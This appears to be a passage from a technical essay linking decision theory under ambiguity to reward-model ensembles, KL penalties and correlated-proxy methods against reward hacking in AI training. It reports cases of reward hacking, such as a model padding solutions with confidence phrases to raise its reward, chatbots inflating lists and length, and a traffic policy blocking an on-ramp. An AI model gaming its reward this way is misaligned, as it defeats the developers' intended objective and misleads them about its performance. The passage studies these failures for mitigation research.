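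The two remedies can respond in opposite ways as the set grows. In the example with a nominal $v$ of 0.75, both pick the mixture when the radius is small. With $0 and $100,000 as reference outcomes, the maxmin rule switches to shares above a radius of 0.075, while the certainty-equivalent rule switches to bonds above 0.025. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that adding utility functions to the set never makes a person less risk averse under their rule. Certainty equivalents therefore suit an adviser who wants a larger set to mean more caution about risk better than the maxmin rule does. Armbruster and Delage also show how to compute a portfolio using certainty equivalents.

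Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that a person follows the rule exactly when their ranking of gambles is complete, transitive and continuous, they prefer more money to less, and they satisfy an axiom called negative certainty independence. Under this axiom, if a person doesn't prefer a sure amount to a gamble, they still won't prefer it after both are mixed with the same third gamble.

The axiom allows a well-known violation of expected utility. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, more than half of the 95 subjects chose $3,000 for sure over an 80% chance of $4,000, but a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. Dividing the chances of winning in the first pair by four gives the second pair, so an expected-utility maximiser would not switch.

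A set of just two utility functions can produce this switch. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use $-e^{-0.0002x}$ and $x^{0.8}$. The first function gives the 80% chance of $4,000 its lowest certainty equivalent, $2,904, which is below $3,000. The second gives the lowest certainty equivalents for the other two gambles, $535 for the 20% chance of $4,000 and $530 for the 25% chance of $3,000.

Certainty equivalents also need a unit whose value is not in doubt. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024), in *Caution and Reference Effects*, extend the rule to bundles of goods and acknowledge that measuring everything in money can affect which option a person prefers. In their example, a person is unsure whether a mug is worth $1 or $2. Measured in money, two mugs might be worth only $2, so the person prefers $3. Measured in mugs, $3 might be worth only one and a half mugs, so the person prefers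 two mugs. Reward functions for AI systems usually have no natural unit like money, and one alternative is to set their scale using the system's behaviour under a reference policy.

### Whether the client or the adviser is unsure

Preference robust optimisation usually assumes that the client has one true utility function, which the adviser doesn't know. With enough correct answers from the client, the set of possible functions shrinks to that one. In cautious expected utility, the client behaves as if unsure, and the set describes that behaviour. More answers help the adviser learn the set but don't remove the client's doubt.

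An adviser may confuse the two cases without noticing. Suppose the client considers every $v$ from 0.7 to 0.9 plausible and follows the certainty-equivalent rule. The client will take $50,000 over any less than 90% chance of $100,000, because at least one function in the set ranks the sure amount higher. An adviser who assumes there is one true function will conclude that $v$ is 0.9 and that no doubt remains.

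If utility is linear between the three amounts, the function with $v$ = 0.9 is the most risk averse, so it gives every gamble over those amounts its lowest certainty equivalent. No choice among these gambles would therefore reveal the rest of the range. The client's doubt shows in choices only if different functions give the lowest certainty equivalent for different gambles, as in the example with two functions.

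Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest a way to approximate the client's set from a limited number of answers. The adviser asks for the certainty equivalents of several gambles and excludes any utility function that values one of them lower than the client did. For example, if the client values the even chance of $10,000 at $3,500, a function that values it at $3,000 is excluded, but one that values it at $4,500 can stay. The answers therefore limit how risk averse the functions can be, but they don't show how many less risk-averse ones the client takes seriously.

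## Disagreeing reward models in language-model training

Companies that train language models have people compare many thousands of pairs of answers, then fit a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer. If they fit several reward models to the same comparisons, the models will score some new answers differently. The developers then have a set of objectives, and have to decide how much influence to give the lowest score each answer receives.

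### Training against a reward model

A language model gives each possible answer to a prompt some probability. Write $\pi$ for these probabilities after training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy from which training starts, and $r$ for the reward model's score. Developers usually look for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$E_\pi[r] - \beta R(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $R$ is relative entropy and β is the KL coefficient. The solution gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. This is the exponential tilting that the saver's opponent used, but towards high scores instead of low ones. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give answer A, which scores 1, and answer B, which scores 0. With β = 1 the trained model gives A 73% of the time, and with β = 0.1 it does so more than 99.99% of the time.

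The same tilting magnifies the reward model's mistakes. An answer that it overrates by one point gets 2.7 times the weight it should when β is 1, and about 22,000 times the weight it should when β is 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the resulting loss of true reward, which includes the exponential of the error's size divided by β.

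Over-optimisation, or reward hacking, occurs when the score keeps rising but the answers stop improving or get worse. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) give a clear example in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it according to how confidently it answered "Yes" when asked whether its own solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it fell sharply while the reward kept rising. By then, the solutions were full of phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

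### A multiplier formula for rewards

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, propose replacing the score with a more cautious one (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of training just described). For each answer they start from a distribution $p$ of possible scores, such as equal weight on each member of an ensemble of reward models. An imagined opponent can change the weights, at a price of β per unit of relative entropy. Citing Hansen and Sargent's book on robustness, they obtain the effective reward

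$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{E_Q[r] + \beta R(Q,p)\big\} = -\beta \ln E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

This is the saver's multiplier formula with scores in place of utilities and ensemble members in place of states of the world.

Suppose eight of ten members score an answer 1 and the other two score it 0. The last column of the table uses an approximation explained below.

| β | Opponent's weight on the two low scorers | Effective reward | Mean minus variance penalty |
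|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | Nearly 1 | 0.16 | −0.09 |
| 0.05 | Nearly 1 | 0.08 | −0.98 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | No lower limit |

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues had already tried three ways of combining an ensemble's scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that all three come from the formula.

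When β is large, $e^{-r/\beta}$ is close to $1 - r/\beta + r^2/(2\beta^2)$. Averaging this over the members, taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β gives

$$\tilde r \approx \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean score and $\sigma^2$ the variance. This is the variance rule, and it is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution. As β grows, the variance term disappears and leaves the mean.

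When β is small, the lowest score dominates the average of $e^{-r/\beta}$. If a share $s$ of the members give that score, the effective reward is close to the lowest score plus $\beta\ln(1/s)$. In the example, the added term is 0.1 × ln 5, or 0.16, when β is 0.1. It shrinks to 0 as β does.

### Problems with the variance penalty

At β = 0.1, the variance rule gives the answer a reward of −0.09, although no member scores it below 0. Hahami and colleagues point out that no reweighting of the ensemble could produce a negative reward, because every weighted average of zeros and ones is between 0 and 1.

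The variance rule also penalises an answer when members disagree in its favour. Suppose all ten members give one answer a score of 1, and nine give a second answer 1 while the tenth gives it 2. With β = 0.1, the variance rule gives the first answer a reward of 1 and the second only 0.6, even though no member prefers the first. The exact formula gives the second answer 1.01.

Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores contains little information beyond a mean and a rough variance. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%. Their advice is reasonable when β is large compared with the spread of scores. In the ten-member example, though, the rule gives a score below every member's when β is less than about 0.11, and developers often use smaller values.

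### A separate opponent for every answer

The formula lets the opponent choose new weights for each answer, so the worst case may combine one member's score for one answer with another member's score for the next. This can be more cautious than guarding against any single member. Suppose two members score three answers as follows.

| | First member | Second member | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
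| Answer A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A language model trained on the lowest score that any reward model gives each response will favour C. But a language model that gave A and B equally often would average 0.5 under either reward model, which is higher than C's score under both. Onatski and Williams had a similar problem when their central bank's opponent could push all eleven relationships to their limits at once.

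Pessimism is also an assumption. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian derivation leads to $+\beta \ln E_p[e^{r/\beta}]$ instead, which rewards disagreement. In the example with ten members and β = 1, this gives 0.86, above the mean of 0.80. A developer cannot determine which sign to use from the ensemble's scores.

### What fixes the size of the set

The choice of ensemble members limits the opponent, which can move weight among their scores but cannot add a new score, just as the climate planner's opponent could not add a damage function. If all ten members give a bad answer a score of 1, the answer's effective reward is 1 for any value of β.

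Within that limit, β determines how far the opponent can go. Hahami and colleagues use the same β to hold the trained model near the reference policy and to charge the opponent. They acknowledge that the two coefficients "need not coincide" and say they tie them "for simplicity". Separating them gives

$$\tilde r = -\theta \ln E_p\big[e^{-r/\theta}\big],$$

with the economists' θ, which they calibrate separately for each problem, as the price of distrusting the ensemble.

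If θ is set equal to β, a developer who lowers β to let the model learn more from the reward also strengthens the opponent. This is partly reasonable, because a model that moves further from the reference policy will produce answers less like the ones people compared, and reward models deserve less trust on such answers. But the comparisons give no reason to set θ equal to β rather than, say, a hundred times β.

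Coste and colleagues used very different values for θ and the KL coefficient β. In one set of runs they multiplied the variance by 0.1, which corresponds to a θ of 5, and set β to 0.01. Setting θ equal to β would have meant multiplying the variance by 50. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen multiple may compensate for ensembles whose spread is a poor measure of their errors. They report no training runs, so nobody yet knows whether their default works better.

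θ also depends on the units of reward, as it did on the units of the saver's utility. Reward models usually assume that people prefer an answer scoring one point higher 73% of the time, which gives the members a common unit but no common zero. Adding a constant to one member's scores for every answer to a prompt changes none of its predictions, but it can change which member has the lowest score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore added a term to the training of each reward model that pulls the scores of each compared pair towards a sum of zero. This is a version of the scaling problem in the investor's set of utility functions, and their remedy is also a convention.

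### The set of rewards implied by a KL penalty

Even with a single reward model, the KL penalty provides some robustness. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out exactly which reward changes it covers. (They write the penalty weight as 1/β, so the formulas here invert their β.)

Suppose the true reward of answer $y$ is $r(y) - \Delta(y)$, so that a positive $\Delta$ means the reward model overrates the answer. The set contains every pattern of errors with

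$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\Delta(y)/\beta} \le 1.$$

For every pattern in the set, the policy's average true reward is at least $E_\pi[r] - \beta R(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the value that training maximised. To see why, apply the multiplier formula to the errors, which gives

$$E_\pi[\Delta] \le \beta R(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \ln E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big].$$

The last term is zero or negative for every pattern in the set. The worst pattern for a given policy is $\Delta(y) = \beta \ln\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$, so the opponent cuts the reward most for the answers whose probability training has raised most.

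In the example with answers A and B and β = 1, the opponent lowers A's reward by 0.38 and raises B's by 0.62. Both answers then have a reward of 0.62, so changing how often the model gives each one would not raise its expected reward.

| β | Chance of A after training | Limit on how far A's reward can fall | Guaranteed average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 6.9 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.69 | 0.62 |
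| 0.1 | Over 99.99% | 0.07 | 0.93 |

A larger β therefore means a larger set. In general, an answer's reward can fall by at most $\beta \ln(1/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so the set allows bigger errors for answers that the reference policy rarely gives. The guarantee of 0.93 in the last row is the highest but covers far fewer errors. Suppose people really value A at 0.6 and B at 0.8. The reward errors are then inside the set for β = 1, and the trained model averages 0.65, above its guarantee. They are outside the set for β = 0.1, and that model almost always gives A and averages 0.6.

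In this set, the opponent can lower one answer's reward only by raising another's, so even a reward model whose only error is overrating one answer falls outside the set. The guarantee then falls by the last term of the inequality above, which is small if the answer is rare and β is not too low. If the reference policy gives that answer one time in a million and the reward model overrates it by one point, the guarantee falls by 0.002 when β is 0.1 and by 0.31 when β is 0.05.

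Changing β affects this set and the ensemble's in opposite ways. Raising β allows larger errors in the set implied by the KL penalty, but it weakens the opponent in the formula of Hahami and colleagues. A developer who ties the coefficients and lowers β therefore loses some of the first kind of protection and gains some of the second, and no evidence establishes how much of one is exchanged for the other. The KL penalty's set also doesn't depend on how many comparisons people made or how well the reward model predicts them, so it allows the same error for a reward model fitted to a hundred comparisons as for one fitted to a million.

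### Early experiments with ensembles

Coste and colleagues used small language models and a large "gold" reward model that stood in for people. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, sometimes with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. The researchers then trained five smaller reward models on the same labelled pairs, changing only the random seed.

The first test used best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. With $n$ as high as 12,500, an ensemble raised the gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single reward model. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimisation, while taking the lowest score or using the variance rule did not.

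In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a KL penalty. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough with these rules, while a single reward model required 0.2, and performance was noticeably worse. Ensembles of four and five members worked about equally well, as did a wide range of weights on the variance, so these results give little guidance on the right θ.

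Eisenstein and colleagues obtained more mixed results with real human comparisons. They pretrained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, and turned each into five reward models, again changing only the seed. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on answers like those in their training data, but often disagreed on other kinds of answers. Two reward models with different pretraining picked different winners more than half the time when used to select the best of 16 summaries or chatbot replies.

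For the largest of these reward models, the researchers measured how often the best-of-n summary beat one from the original language model, as judged by a bigger reward model.

| Scores used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining | 90% |

The choice of reward models mattered more than the rule for combining their scores. Taking the mean usually worked as well as any other rule. Taking the lowest score did worse overall, although it did slightly better on summaries when the reward models were small. Hahami and colleagues say this rule does worse because it discards all the other scores.

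### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five kinds of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent. When they trained a chatbot to be helpful, the share of its replies written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the human comparisons. When they trained a model to write high-quality summaries, its summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When they trained for factual accuracy instead, the summaries became short and left out numbers. Reward models with different pretraining all gave higher scores to outputs with these changes.

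Their explanation is that the members of an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases that resemble their training data. Training the language model can push it towards answers quite unlike those data, and all the members may make the same mistake about them. The opponent exploits disagreement among the members, which is then smallest for the answers where it is most needed.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead measures directly how unfamiliar an answer is. A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal features, and a large prediction error indicates an answer unlike those in its training data. The error is then used as a penalty. In best-of-n selection on school mathematics, putting about 60% to 80% of the weight on the penalty and the rest on the reward mostly worked better than using either alone. The best weight was found by trying several, so this method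 also requires tuning the amount of caution.

Reward models can also share errors because developers build them from existing language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma to words about relationships. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based model scored "Love" highest and a Llama-based one "Freedom", though the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that reward models give slightly higher scores to answers written by the language model they were built from.

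The reward models in an ensemble built entirely on Llama could therefore agree closely and still reflect Llama's biases more than people's preferences. Mixing the two families would reveal this bias, but not one that both learned from similar text.

Adding reward models to an ensemble does not remove an error they all share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the result of training on its mean approaches the result of training on the average reward model of that type, and the difference shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of members. If reward models of that type are right on average, this is the same as training on the true reward. Otherwise, the reward used in training still contains their shared bias, however large the ensemble.

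Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, estimate how much independent information an ensemble contains. If the errors of $J$ members have an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging their scores reduces the error variance as much as averaging

$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent members would. Four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of members would be worth only 1.8. The true correlation may be lower, since the researchers measured errors against another reward model, and its own mistakes look like errors that all the others share.

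They also compared rules for combining five reward models to pick one of 32 solutions to a mathematics problem. Taking the lowest score and penalizing disagreement each led to a correct choice on 13 of 120 problems, and taking the plain mean did so on 12. The test is too small to show that the rules are equally good, but it gives no reason to prefer the cautious ones. The mean of the five models beat the average single model by 2.8 percentage points.

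Their most important result for sizing the set is a short proof that an error shared by every member of an ensemble cannot be detected from the members' scores. Suppose every member scores an answer 1. The correct score may be 1, or it may be 0, with every member overrating the answer by one point. The scores and the disagreement between them are the same in both cases, so no calculation on the scores can tell the cases apart. That requires outside evidence about the answer.

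Rentschler and Roberts tested both remedies in their mathematics experiment. They averaged the judgements of four language models from different families, which made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The model being trained had found forms of bad reasoning that most judges accepted. Because they used an average, the test doesn't show whether the most sceptical judge would have kept rejecting that reasoning. They then returned to a single judge and showed it the correct answers to some of the problems. Accuracy remained stable when the judge saw 10% of the answers and declined slightly when it saw 1%.

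## Reward hacking and the set of objectives correlated with a proxy

A proxy reward is the reward a system maximises in place of a true reward that nobody has managed to write down. It can be a learned reward model or a simple measurement. In a traffic simulator where software controls some of the cars joining a motorway, designers might reward high average speed, because in ordinary traffic higher speeds go with shorter journeys. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained a policy on this reward, and it learned to stop a car on the on-ramp indefinitely. Traffic on the motorway sped up, but the cars stuck on the ramp never arrived.

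They use this pattern to define reward hacking more precisely. A proxy is r-correlated with the true reward if their correlation is $r > 0$ over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when training on such a proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference policy. In the traffic test, the reference policy imitates a standard model of human driving. Training on speed alone lowered the true reward from −2,280 to −57,380.

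In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) use this definition to form a set of every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is $r$ on the reference policy's behaviour. They then look for the policy with the highest worst-case reward over that set. A lower $r$ lets the true reward differ more from the proxy, so lowering $r$ serves the same purpose as enlarging the set.

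### The worst case over correlated rewards

Like the investor's utility functions, the rewards need a common scale, so Liu and colleagues give each one the same mean and standard deviation on the reference policy's behaviour. If these are 0 and 1, and $P$ is the proxy after the same adjustment, the set contains every reward $R$ with

$$E_{\text{ref}}[R] = 0, \qquad E_{\text{ref}}[R^2] = 1, \qquad E_{\text{ref}}[RP] = r.$$

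A different mean $M$ and standard deviation $V$ would change each policy's worst-case value from $v$ to $M + Vv$, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The ranking would stay the same even if $V$ were unknown, because a policy with a higher $v$ still does better after the opponent picks the most harmful $V$. But a different reference policy could change the ranking, just as different reference outcomes changed the investor's portfolio.

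To find the worst case, split each reward into a part that follows the proxy and a part that does not:

$$R = rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,N,$$

where $N$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with $P$ on the reference policy's behaviour. The imagined opponent chooses only $N$. Let $g$ be the new policy's average of $P$, which is its gain in proxy reward over the reference policy. Let $d_\pi$ and $d_{\text{ref}}$ be the shares of time that the two policies spend in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. The chi-squared divergence,

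$$\chi^2 = E_\pi\left[\frac{d_\pi}{d_{\text{ref}}} - 1\right],$$

measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved. The proxy accounts for $g^2$ of this movement, and the opponent can use the rest to lower the average of $N$ to $-\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$. The guaranteed gain in true reward is therefore

$$r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

Suppose a delivery robot's reference policy uses six routes equally often. The proxy scores routes A, B and C at +1 and routes D, E and F at −1. A trained policy uses only A and B, each half the time, so $g$ is 1 and $\chi^2$ is 2.

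| Route | Proxy | Share of trips after training | Worst-case reward, $r$ = 0.9 | Worst-case reward, $r$ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +1 | 50% each | 0.46 | −0.52 |
| C | +1 | 0% | 1.77 | 2.23 |
| D, E and F | −1 | 0% | −0.90 | −0.40 |

The guaranteed gain falls from 0.46 at $r$ = 0.9 to −0.52 at $r$ = 0.4, crossing zero at about $r$ = 0.71. The opponent lowers the gain by making C the good route and A and B poor ones. A more cautious policy that used A, B and C equally would have the same proxy gain of 1 but a $\chi^2$ of only 1, so its guaranteed gain would be $r$, which is always positive.

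Laidlaw and colleagues had already proved a lower bound on the gain,

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

For the policy that uses A and B, this gives 0.43 at $r$ = 0.9 and −0.74 at $r$ = 0.4. The new formula gives higher values because it is the exact worst case. However, both formulas are positive under the same condition, $g^2 > (1-r^2)\chi^2$, so the new one doesn't certify any additional policies as improvements. It does change which policy scores highest and how strongly the score depends on $r$. As $r$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the weight on the penalty relative to the proxy grows about 20-fold in the new formula and 2.3-fold in the old one.

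Both penalties penalise behaviour that is rare under the reference policy more heavily than the usual KL penalty does. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the chi-squared and KL penalties in a small language model, using five training runs for each. With the chi-squared penalty, the trained model's answers beat the reference model's in 52% to 54% of comparisons. With the KL penalty, the median win rate was similar, but one run fell to 12%.

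The penalty should also compare the states the policies lead to, not only their actions at each step. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, one policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

### Results in five environments

Liu and colleagues tested their method on five problems.

- In traffic, the proxy rewards speed where the true reward counts journey time.
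- In a pandemic simulator, the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns.
- In diabetes treatment, the proxy counts the cost to the patient and the true reward measures health risk.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy adds a bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- In language-model training, the proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.

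The main baseline was occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), the earlier method of Laidlaw and colleagues. The table gives true rewards in each problem's own units. Worst-case scores are in standard deviations, and the reference policy scores 0 on that scale.

| Environment | True reward: reference | True reward: ORPO | True reward: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
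| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Diabetes | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The max-min policy has a better worst case than ORPO in all five problems, though the difference is small in the tomato problem. It also earns a higher true reward than the reference policy in all five, while ORPO earns less than the reference policy in the pandemic problem. But the max-min policy's true reward is lower than ORPO's in the traffic, tomato and language-model problems. An ensemble of five reward models, the approach described in the previous section, scored 16.12 in the language-model problem, lower than either method.

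Some of the improvement comes from better estimation. Both methods train a second network, called a discriminator, to estimate the ratio $d_\pi/d_{\text{ref}}$, but the original ORPO trained it only briefly. Training ORPO's discriminator fully improved its worst case for diabetes from −27.5 to −8.8, and changing to the max-min objective then improved it to −1.7. In traffic, better estimation alone only improved the worst case from −19,600 to −13,500.

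Every worst-case score in the table is below zero. The reference policy is always available and scores 0, so a policy that maximised the worst case would score at least 0. Training evidently failed to find the best policy for the stated objective. The trained policies are much more robust than ORPO's, but none is guaranteed to improve on the reference policy.

### Choosing r by search

Liu and colleagues write that there is "currently no principled method" for selecting the best $r$. They trained a policy at each value from 0.1 to 0.9 and picked the $r$ whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen values were 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for diabetes, and 0.4 for both the tomatoes and the language model. They point out that Laidlaw and colleagues tuned their penalty on the true reward, which real developers could not do.

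This search gives each policy a different test, because $r$ also defines the set used to score it. The traffic policy trained at $r$ = 0.3 scores −2,795 against the set for $r$ = 0.1, −268 against its own set, and −22 against the set for $r$ = 0.9. A policy can therefore look better simply because its test is easier.

With perfect training, the search would always favour the highest $r$ on the list, because the guaranteed gain of any policy with a positive proxy gain rises with $r$, so the best achievable guarantee never falls. Sizing the set this way would therefore mean trusting the proxy as much as the list allowed, whatever its real correlation with the true reward. The search selected lower values of $r$ in four of the five problems only because training worked better at some settings than others.

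Liu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, starting with a moderate $r$, since values around 0.3 to 0.4 worked well in the traffic and tomato environments. But at $r$ = 0.4, the true reward was −113,500 in the diabetes environment and −19.2 in the pandemic environment, both well below the reference policy's. A lower $r$ should in principle keep the policy closer to the reference policy, so this failure again suggests a problem with training, but a developer who chose 0.4 to be careful would still have made the diabetes patient worse off.

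Choosing a set's size by performance can be sensible when the performance is real. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2017) compares several ways of sizing a set of probability models around a data set. One common way is to pick a confidence level, such as 95%, and include every model within it. Another is to redraw samples from the data many times and pick the size that gives the best average result.

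Neither worked well for a portfolio of ten assets with 50 months of returns. The usual confidence levels, from 90% to 99%, gave very conservative portfolios, while the best average result came from using no robustness. Gotoh and colleagues recommend looking at the variance of the results as well as their average. In the portfolio example, a modest amount of robustness reduced the variance by 42% and expected utility by only 0.07%.

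So a size based on evidence can still be a poor choice for the decision. But Gotoh and colleagues could measure performance on actual asset returns, and such data can show that a set is too large or too small. The worst-case return in the search over $r$ is calculated from the proxy, the policy and $r$, without any observation of the true reward, so it can't show whether the true reward is in the set.

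### Estimating r from an audit

Evidence about $r$ is available in principle, because $r$ is an ordinary correlation. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues suggest obtaining the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour and comparing it with the proxy. Statisticians can then put a confidence interval around the observed correlation with a method called Fisher's transformation. It replaces the correlation $\hat r$ by

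$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\hat r}{1-\hat r},$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ independent cases.

Suppose experts carefully judge 100 of the delivery robot's trips under the reference policy, and their scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy. Then $z$ is 0.549 with a standard error of 0.102, so the 95% interval for $z$ runs from 0.350 to 0.748. Converting back gives an interval for $r$ of about 0.34 to 0.63. A cautious developer would use the lower end, where any policy with a positive proxy gain has its smallest guaranteed gain.

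The table applies this to a policy that uses routes A and B for 40% of trips each and C for the other 20%. Its proxy gain is 1 and its $\chi^2$ is 1.16.

| Trips audited | 95% interval for $r$ | Guaranteed gain at the lower end |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 | −0.04 |
| 400 | 0.42 to 0.57 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.10 |

With 100 audited trips, the developer can't rule out at the chosen confidence level that this policy is worse than the reference policy, but with 400 they can. The size of the set now depends on the data, and more data make the method less cautious.

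For a learned reward model, prediction error can serve the same purpose. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a proxy's mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true reward's variance, then $r$ is at least $1-\varepsilon$. An error of 30% of the variance would guarantee an $r$ of at least 0.7.

Random mistakes by the experts in an audit lower the observed correlation and make the set too large. A bias that the experts share with the proxy raises the observed correlation and makes the set too small, which is more dangerous. The audited cases must be independent, because a hundred moments from a single car journey contain much less information than one moment from each of a hundred journeys.

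Liu and colleagues also propose a way to proceed without an estimate of $r$. For each $r$, one would find the best worst-case result that any policy can achieve and measure how far each policy falls short of it. One would then choose the policy whose largest shortfall across the values of $r$ is smallest. This removes the advantage that an easy test gives to a high $r$. They leave this method to future work, and someone would still have to decide which values of $r$ to consider.

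### Where the reference policy never goes

The correlation is measured only over what the reference policy does. If the policy rarely does something, the true reward for it can be extremely low without much effect on the correlation, the mean or the variance. For something the policy does a fraction $q$ of the time, with an average proxy score of 0, the lowest possible true reward is $-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$.

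| How often the reference policy does it | Lowest possible reward, $r$ = 0.5 | Lowest possible reward, $r$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 100 | −8.6 | −4.3 |
| 1 time in 10,000 | −87 | −44 |
| 1 time in a million | −866 | −436 |
| Never | No limit | No limit |

Raising $r$ from 0.5 to 0.9 would require a far better proxy, yet it only halves the possible damage. Making the behaviour a hundred times rarer increases the possible damage tenfold. Rarer behaviour is also harder to detect, since an audit of 100 random cases has only a 1% chance of including behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 cases.

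The set does not restrict the reward for behaviour that the reference policy never produces, and auditing the reference policy cannot help. The blocked on-ramp is nearly such a case, since human drivers hardly ever stop there indefinitely. Developers could have someone judge the trained policy's behaviour instead, which would expose the blocked ramp, but further training might lead the policy to other behaviour that nobody has judged.

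Taken literally, the max-min objective rules out any such behaviour, including improvements that the reference policy never tried, because even one unfamiliar action makes the worst case infinitely bad. The tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, whose penalty has the same property, suggest how much improvement this can prevent. In the pandemic simulator, the reference policy scored −12.3 and a policy trained directly on the true reward scored −2.7. The best policy trained on the proxy with a penalty scored −10.2, a gain about a fifth as large.

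Liu and colleagues exclude unfamiliar behaviour from their worst-case scores and report its frequency separately. In the tomato environment, this affects which method looks safer. ORPO with the fully trained discriminator has a better worst case than the max-min policy (−1.09 against −1.37), but it is in unfamiliar situations about three times as often (0.003% of the time against 0.001%). The max-min policy is therefore safer only if an unfamiliar step could score below about −13,500, and we can't tell from the reference policy's behaviour whether it could.

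In the pandemic and diabetes tests, the discriminator detected no unfamiliar behaviour under any method. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed such behaviour.

### Reward functions built from known features

One way to limit the damage is to assume more about the true reward. In a second version of their method, Liu and colleagues consider only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, with weights of zero or more. In traffic, the features are speed, acceleration and the gap between cars. The opponent then chooses three weights instead of a separate reward for every situation.

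If a reward is a weighted sum of features, evidence from ordinary driving is also useful in other situations, because the same weights determine the reward for a stopped car. But this works only for features that vary in the reference policy's behaviour. If the reference policy never caused any political harm, an audit of its behaviour could not show how much weight that harm should get.

Liu and colleagues scored the policies under three assumptions about the true reward. In the table, "linear" is the policy trained with the proxy's features and "general" is the one trained against all correlated rewards.

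| Rewards the opponent may use | Traffic: linear | Traffic: general | Pandemic: linear | Pandemic: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums of the proxy's features | 0.20 | −0.06 | 0.65 | −1.11 |
| Weighted sums of the true reward's features | −0.12 | −0.06 | −0.17 | −1.11 |
| All correlated rewards | −11,900 | −268 | −682,000 | −63 |

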